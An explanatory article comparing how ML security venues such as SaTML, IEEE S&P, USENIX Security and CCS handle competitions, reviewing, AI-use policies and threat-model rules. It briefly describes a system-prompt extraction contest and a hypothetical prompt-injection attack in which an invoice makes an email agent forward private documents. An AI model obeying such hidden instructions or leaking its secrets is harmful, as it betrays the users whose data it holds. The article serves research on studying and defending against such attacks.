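François Frankart and colleagues came closer to the original complaint in a third paper, on systems that detect fraud on Ethereum, a blockchain. Most researchers let an attacker directly change the numbers the model receives, but a real fraudster can change them only by making valid transactions, which cost money. The team therefore used gradients to find a promising direction, then searched for valid transactions that would move the numbers that way. Against one type of model, 78.4 percent of attacks succeeded with only two or three transactions, while another type resisted 85.2 percent of attacks. So real attackers might have some use for gradients after all, if they can turn the results into actions they can take.

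### Competitions

SaTML also runs a competition track. Researchers propose a task and supply the data, other teams compete for the best score, and the organisers present the results at the conference, according to SaTML's *Competitions*. The Copenhagen edition had a contest on detecting Android malware as it changes over time and tries to avoid detection. The Munich edition had two "capture the flag" contests, one on private databases and one on AI agents, in which teams try to get hold of something a system is supposed to protect.

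Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues ran an early contest of this kind for language models at the 2024 meeting. They put a secret string in a model's instructions. In the first phase, teams built defences to stop the model from revealing it. In the second, teams chatted with one another's defended models to try to extract the secrets. Every defence failed at least once. The organisers published more than 137,000 of the attackers' conversations.

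Defensive distillation and the ICLR defences had been tested by their own designers, whereas here other people attacked the defences and had a reason to do it well. A defence that fails once in thousands of attempts may still be useful, though, so "every defence failed" is a harsher verdict here than it would be for a spam filter.

### How reviewing changed

SaTML had moved its submissions from OpenReview to HotCRP by the 2025 meeting, according to IEEE SaTML's call, *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The chairs gave no reason there for the move. Many of SaTML's reviewers already knew HotCRP from S&P, so SaTML may have switched simply for convenience.

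The 2025 call also describes two rounds of review. Each paper first gets two reviews. If the chairs then see no way for SaTML to accept it, they reject it, and the authors can submit it elsewhere a few weeks sooner. The remaining papers get further reviews. The chairs said they wanted to reduce the load on reviewers. S&P used the same arrangement for its 2023 meeting, and its chairs described it in much the same terms. The drawback is that two unsympathetic reviewers can end a paper's chances before anyone else reads it, which is a bigger risk for unusual work.

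Authors whose papers pass the first round have two weeks to exchange anonymous messages with their reviewers. They can correct mistakes, answer questions, add new results that help settle a point, and revise the paper itself. S&P has a similar exchange, but its reviewers judge the paper as first submitted. Although SaTML uses software from the security conferences, its discussion phase is closer to ICLR's, where authors can also upload new versions during the discussion.

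IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives nearly the same timetable for Munich. Authors submitted by 24 September 2025, heard about early rejections on 29 October, discussed and revised their papers from 19 November to 3 December, and received decisions on 10 December. The process took eleven weeks, compared with nearly fourteen for the first cycle of S&P 2026 and more than sixteen for the second, though S&P had far more papers to review.

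In 2025, SaTML still offered major revisions to a limited number of papers, after S&P had stopped offering them. S&P now either accepts or rejects each paper, and it publishes each accepted paper with a short statement of why the committee accepted it and what concerns remained.

### Shared organisers

Several people help run both conferences. Papernot, one of SaTML's founders, was associate chair of S&P in 2023 and is one of its two program chairs for 2026, with Cristina Nita-Rotaru, and for 2027, with Michelle Mazurek. S&P's program chairs normally serve two years, first as the junior chair and then as the senior one, and help decide how the conference reviews papers.

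Carmela Troncoso sits on the steering committees of both SaTML and S&P. IEEE TCSP lists nine members of S&P's steering committee in 2025. Besides Troncoso, they include Alina Oprea, Thorsten Holz and Christopher Kruegel, who had all co-written papers at the first SaTML. Holz was also TCSP's chair, and Oprea was to be general chair of S&P in 2026.

Such overlap is common in computer security, where the same people review for several conferences. It doesn't make SaTML a branch of S&P, since SaTML's steering committee also includes Zico Kolter and Been Kim, who come from machine learning, and Timnit Gebru, who is best known for work on bias in AI systems. But the shared organisers make it easy for each conference to borrow from the other, and S&P has done so at least once.

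### The generative AI policy

For the 2025 meeting, SaTML's chairs encouraged authors to use "any suitable tools", including language models, provided they described any model that was integral to their method and took responsibility for everything in the paper. The chairs had adapted this rule from the NeurIPS 2024 call for papers. They wrote a longer and more cautious policy for 2026, and S&P's chairs acknowledge in *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* that they based their own on it. The S&P policy still contains, almost word for word, a sentence from SaTML's 2025 rule about keeping all content accurate and original whatever tools authors use.

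S&P's policy allows authors to use language models but tells them to consider the decision carefully, to disclose it and to give their reasons. It then sets three criteria:

- **Originality.** Authors answer for all text and figures, and for finding and citing earlier work themselves. If they used a model to improve their writing, they must include a standard sentence that says so and confirms that they checked the output.
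- **Transparency.** Authors must explain any use of a model that is integral to their method, and how they dealt with the limitations. One example is a result that others can't reproduce because the model is not open. They must also develop and validate for themselves any idea that came from a model.
- **Responsibility.** Authors who collect training data should think about consent and intellectual property. They must also justify the environmental footprint of their experiments, for example by explaining why they needed a language model at all, why they chose one of that size, and how they kept the number of queries down. They don't have to calculate the footprint exactly.

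If a paper breaks these rules, chairs can reject it without further review and can ban all its authors from submitting for more than a year.

IEEE S&P's *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, the call for the 2027 meeting in Montreal, again credits SaTML and keeps three criteria. It widens the policy from language models to generative AI and explicitly requires the disclosure even from authors who only study such systems. Authors now make the disclosure in a field when they register the paper, instead of in a section at the end of the paper as in 2026. An AI system can't be listed as an author.

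The policy depends almost entirely on authors' honesty. Neither call describes a way to detect undisclosed use, and a reviewer can't tell from a finished paper whether its authors developed an idea independently after a model suggested it. Answers to the questions about model size and queries are easier to check against the experiments, and a reviewer might well want them anyway.

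## Which papers each conference takes in 2026

The table compares the rules of six conferences that researchers with a new paper on machine learning security could consider in 2026. The entries for the security conferences and SaTML come mainly from the latest IEEE S&P, USENIX and IEEE SaTML calls and from ACM CCS's *Call for Papers*. Those for NeurIPS and ICML describe the 2025 meetings. A dash means that there is no confirmed figure, though a limit may still apply.

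| Conference | Scope | Paper types | Papers per author | Revisions | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 2027 | Clear application to security or privacy | Research, SoK | 6 per cycle | None before the decision, except material reviewers ask for | Wait a year from the submission date |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems | Research, SoK | 7 per cycle | Small changes after acceptance | Not from the first cycle to the second |
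| CCS 2026 | Real-world security and privacy | Research | 7 per cycle | Minor revision, then a final decision | Not from the first cycle to the second |
| SaTML 2026 | Security, privacy and fairness of machine learning | Research, SoK, position | – | Major revision for a few papers (2025 rule) | Next yearly deadline |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Machine learning in general | Research, datasets and benchmarks, position | – | Written response only | Next yearly deadline |
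| ICML 2025 | Machine learning in general | Research, position | – | Written response only | Next yearly deadline |

The limits per author mostly affect professors with large groups. If someone registers a seventh paper at S&P, the chairs reject every paper that person registered in the cycle. USENIX keeps only the seven with the lowest submission numbers. Under either rule, a student co-author can lose their only paper because a supervisor registered too many. A group that has reached its limit also has a reason to send its next paper elsewhere, such as to SaTML.

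S&P's one-year wait is the strictest of the resubmission rules. It applies even to a completely rewritten paper if the intellectual contribution is the same. Authors can still submit to another conference immediately. In 2025, IEEE S&P sent final decisions for its first cycle on 9 September, and SaTML's deadline was 15 days later. CCS's next deadline was the following January, and USENIX Security's was in February. The timing may be a coincidence, but it made SaTML a convenient place to submit papers that S&P had just rejected.

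### The CCS note on machine learning papers

S&P has no special rules for machine learning. Its 2026 call listed more than thirty topics, four of them on machine learning: new attacks on learning systems, protecting the data in them, keeping them accurate and available, and verifying their security and privacy properties. CCS and USENIX Security give much more detail about which papers they want.

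CCS now has ten reviewing tracks, including one called Security and Privacy of Machine Learning. The list published by ACM CCS shows three chairs for that track and one or two for each of the others. This suggests a heavy reviewing load, although the chairs don't give submission figures by track.

Authors who use machine learning to solve a security problem must choose the track for that problem. A paper on detecting malicious network traffic with a neural network belongs in network security. The chairs want to direct papers to the right reviewers, and someone who works on network attacks can better judge whether the new detector improves on existing ones. USENIX Security has the same rule and extends it to some attacks on models. For example, authors should list a paper under web security if it attacks a system that uses machine learning to detect phishing websites.

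The machine learning track at CCS is for work on the security or privacy of learning systems themselves. The chairs' examples include data poisoning, prompt injection, membership inference, backdoors (where an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever an input contains a secret trigger) and model inversion (where an attacker reconstructs training data from a model). Defences can involve detecting attacks, making training safer, or investigating attacks after they happen.

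Every paper in the track needs a threat model that states who the attacker is, which parts of the system are exposed, how general the attack is, and how practical it is. An attack is general if it works across different kinds of model. The experiments must match the threat model. Authors who think their paper doesn't need a threat model must explain why in a short statement that also justifies their choice of track. The chairs can reject a paper without review if this statement is empty or "dubious". USENIX Security lists the same four points in almost the same words, so one conference presumably borrowed them from the other.

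The CCS chairs then rule out three kinds of work. They don't explain each exclusion separately, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer from the rest of the note.

CCS excludes trial-and-error probes because they rarely show how the next model will behave. Suppose someone types a few hundred prompts into a chatbot and reports the dozen that made it misbehave. The company may block those prompts within a week, and nobody will have learned why they worked or whether similar ones would work elsewhere. The chairs prefer attack patterns that carry over between models, frameworks for assessing risk, and defences with a clear justification. The drawback is that trial and error may be how a new weakness is first found. People who find one this way can still publish it there, but they have to do the systematic work first.

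Purely theoretical papers must offer "actionable security insights". This is a version of a conference-wide rule that theoretical papers must make a convincing case that their results matter in practice. The 2016 differential privacy paper would still qualify, because engineers could use its training method.

Robustness to natural noise is out because noise isn't trying to cause an error. The difference can be very large. Take a simple classifier that computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ from $d$ inputs and decides by whether the score is positive. An attacker who can change the input by a total length of $\epsilon$ will push it in the direction of $w$, or directly against it, and so moves the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$. Random noise of the same length mostly pushes in irrelevant directions, and typically moves the score by only about

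$$\frac{\epsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the attacker's change has about 55 times the effect. Neural networks are more complicated, but they too can be very reliable under random noise and still fail under attack. USENIX Security also excludes work on noise and requires papers on robustness to include an adversary who deliberately interferes with the system.

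Szegedy and colleagues wrote about adversarial examples without an attacker in mind. Under these rules, they would have had to add a threat model or persuade the CCS chairs that they didn't need one.

### Three invented papers

The first hypothetical paper is about an AI agent that a company sells for handling email. The attacker is a stranger who can send messages but has no access to the model. The attacker hides instructions in an ordinary-looking invoice to get the agent to forward private documents. The paper reports how often the attack works on two commercial products and five underlying models.

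This paper fits all three security conferences. The threat model is the deciding factor at CCS and USENIX Security, and this paper specifies the attacker, the exposed part of the system, and the evidence that the attack is general and practical. USENIX gives an existing paper on prompt injection as an example of "Security of ML". S&P reviewers can hold it against the paper if the affected companies haven't been told about the weakness by the rebuttal deadline. SaTML would also be suitable. NeurIPS or ICML might take the paper, but reviewers there would probably want a new method or a finding about learning as well as a successful attack. CCS would probably reject the paper as a collection of examples if it contained only a list of emails that worked against one product.

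A paper that considers no attacker might prove that a classifier trained in a certain way will keep its answer with 99 percent probability when a camera adds random noise to an image. The paper would fit best at NeurIPS or ICML. CCS and USENIX Security would exclude it under their rules on noise, and S&P could reject it for lacking a clear application to security. It could go to SaTML, whose topics include the verification of algorithms, but it would have a stronger case there if it connected the result to security, privacy or fairness.

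Sometimes authors can turn a theorem of this kind into a security result. In a method called randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed at ICML in 2019, a classifier makes many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top answer has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$, then no change to the input shorter than

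$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius $R$ is about 1.16. The noise is still random, but the guarantee now holds against an attacker who picks the worst possible change within that distance. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues published an earlier guarantee of this type at S&P, also in 2019. The mathematics of noise is therefore welcome at a security conference if it says something about an attacker.

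The last paper argues that outside auditors should have access to a model's training data as well as its answers, and it contains no experiments. Its type, rather than its subject, determines where it can be submitted. SaTML accepts position papers. ICML has had a separate track for them since 2024 and NeurIPS since 2025. S&P, USENIX Security and CCS have no such category.

The authors could change the paper to suit a different venue. If they reviewed existing audits and developed a convincing new way to classify them, they could submit it as an SoK paper to S&P, USENIX Security or SaTML, but still not to CCS. If they showed how a company could cheat an auditor who sees only the model's answers, the paper would have an attacker and a research result, and CCS would become an option. Either change would take months and might obscure their original argument.

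### How much machine learning security each conference publishes

There does not seem to be a comparable count for the six conferences. The closest figures from program chairs come from NDSS, another leading security conference, which accepted 211 of 1,311 submissions (16 percent) in 2025. In *NDSS'25 Statistics*, Okhravi and Pöpper (2025) list "ML/AI/LLM Security" as the most common topic among both the accepted and the rejected papers. They add that the topic did not have the highest acceptance rate. Its rate could still be above or below the average, so we can't tell from this whether these papers are less likely to be accepted than others.

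S&P has recent totals but no breakdown by subject. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, an account by program committee member mohannadcse, reports that the conference accepted 118 of 925 papers in its first cycle and 135 of 1,070 in its second, for a total of 253 of 1,995, or just under 13 percent. Submissions rose about 15 percent from the year before, while the number of accepted papers hardly changed.

USENIX Security may well publish more work on the security of machine learning than SaTML does, even though the subject is a small part of its much larger program. At the August 2026 conference, the first session on the subject had eight papers, all on poisoning or backdoors, according to USENIX. The first SaTML had 17 papers on attacks and defences of all kinds.

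One of the eight papers shows what USENIX means by a systems security venue. Tong Liu and colleagues studied pickle, a common format for saving models in Python. Pickle files can run hidden code when opened. The team found 22 ways to load them across five widely used frameworks, and existing scanners missed 19 of these entirely. The weakness is almost unrelated to how the model learns, so the paper would be an odd fit for ICML.

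NeurIPS is bigger still, accepting 5,290 papers in its main track in 2025. If only 1 percent were about security, that would be 53 papers, nearly as many as SaTML's Copenhagen meeting probably had in total.

Counting papers by session name or title would not reliably identify research on the security of machine learning. A count by session name would miss an attack on a phishing detector that USENIX Security files under web security. A search for "LLM" in titles would wrongly include papers that use language models to do other security research. The reviewer mohannadcse reports that a "striking majority" of the 20 papers in their batch used AI, especially language models, to look for unknown vulnerabilities. The count by Olszewski and colleagues has the same weakness.

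### A faulty evaluation at S&P 2024

It also matters whether reviewers at security conferences can judge this work. mohannadcse saw reviewers take considerable care over threat models. Only 2 of the 20 papers got in, and many of the others had found real vulnerabilities but described the attacker vaguely, left the research question unclear or gave a weak justification for the method. This is one reviewer's impression, mostly of papers on other subjects.

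Alec Diallo and Paul Patras published Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples, at S&P in 2024. Sabre filters adversarial noise out of an image and reconstructs the image before classifying it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found signs of gradient masking in the published evaluation and traced them to a bug in the code. After Carlini corrected a single line, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0 percent.

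Diallo and Patras responded by adding a component they had not described in the paper. Carlini found a bug in this version too, and changing one more line brought its accuracy under attack below the baseline. After Carlini put the findings online, Diallo and Patras changed the defence again. Carlini then disabled one line of it during the attack, and accuracy fell back to 0 percent.

The case is embarrassing for S&P because Carlini and Wagner had explained at the same conference seven years earlier how gradient masking misled the designers of defensive distillation. The reviewers could see the warning signs and still accepted the paper. But S&P accepted 261 papers for that meeting, and Carlini wrote about one that looked suspicious. The case shows that a serious error can get through review, but one paper picked for looking suspicious can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

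It also can't show that machine learning conferences do better. ICLR reviewers had accepted the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018. For a fair comparison, the same team would have to attack every defence published at S&P, SaTML and NeurIPS in a given year.

The newer rules on threat models would not have exposed Sabre's bug, since an author can describe the attacker correctly and still make a mistake in the code. Rules on sharing code might have helped. CCS and USENIX Security now require authors to give reviewers their code or explain why they can't, while S&P only encourages sharing it. Reviewers would still need time to read the code. At NDSS in 2025, 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews, or about 22 each, and the organisers noted signs of "reviewer fatigue".

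Corrections like Carlini's often have to come after publication and are awkward to publish at these conferences. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) invited replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results" for the 2026 meeting, but USENIX dropped the category for 2027. Authors can still submit a refutation as ordinary research if it includes a new attack, but fixing one line of someone else's code is hard to present as a novel contribution.
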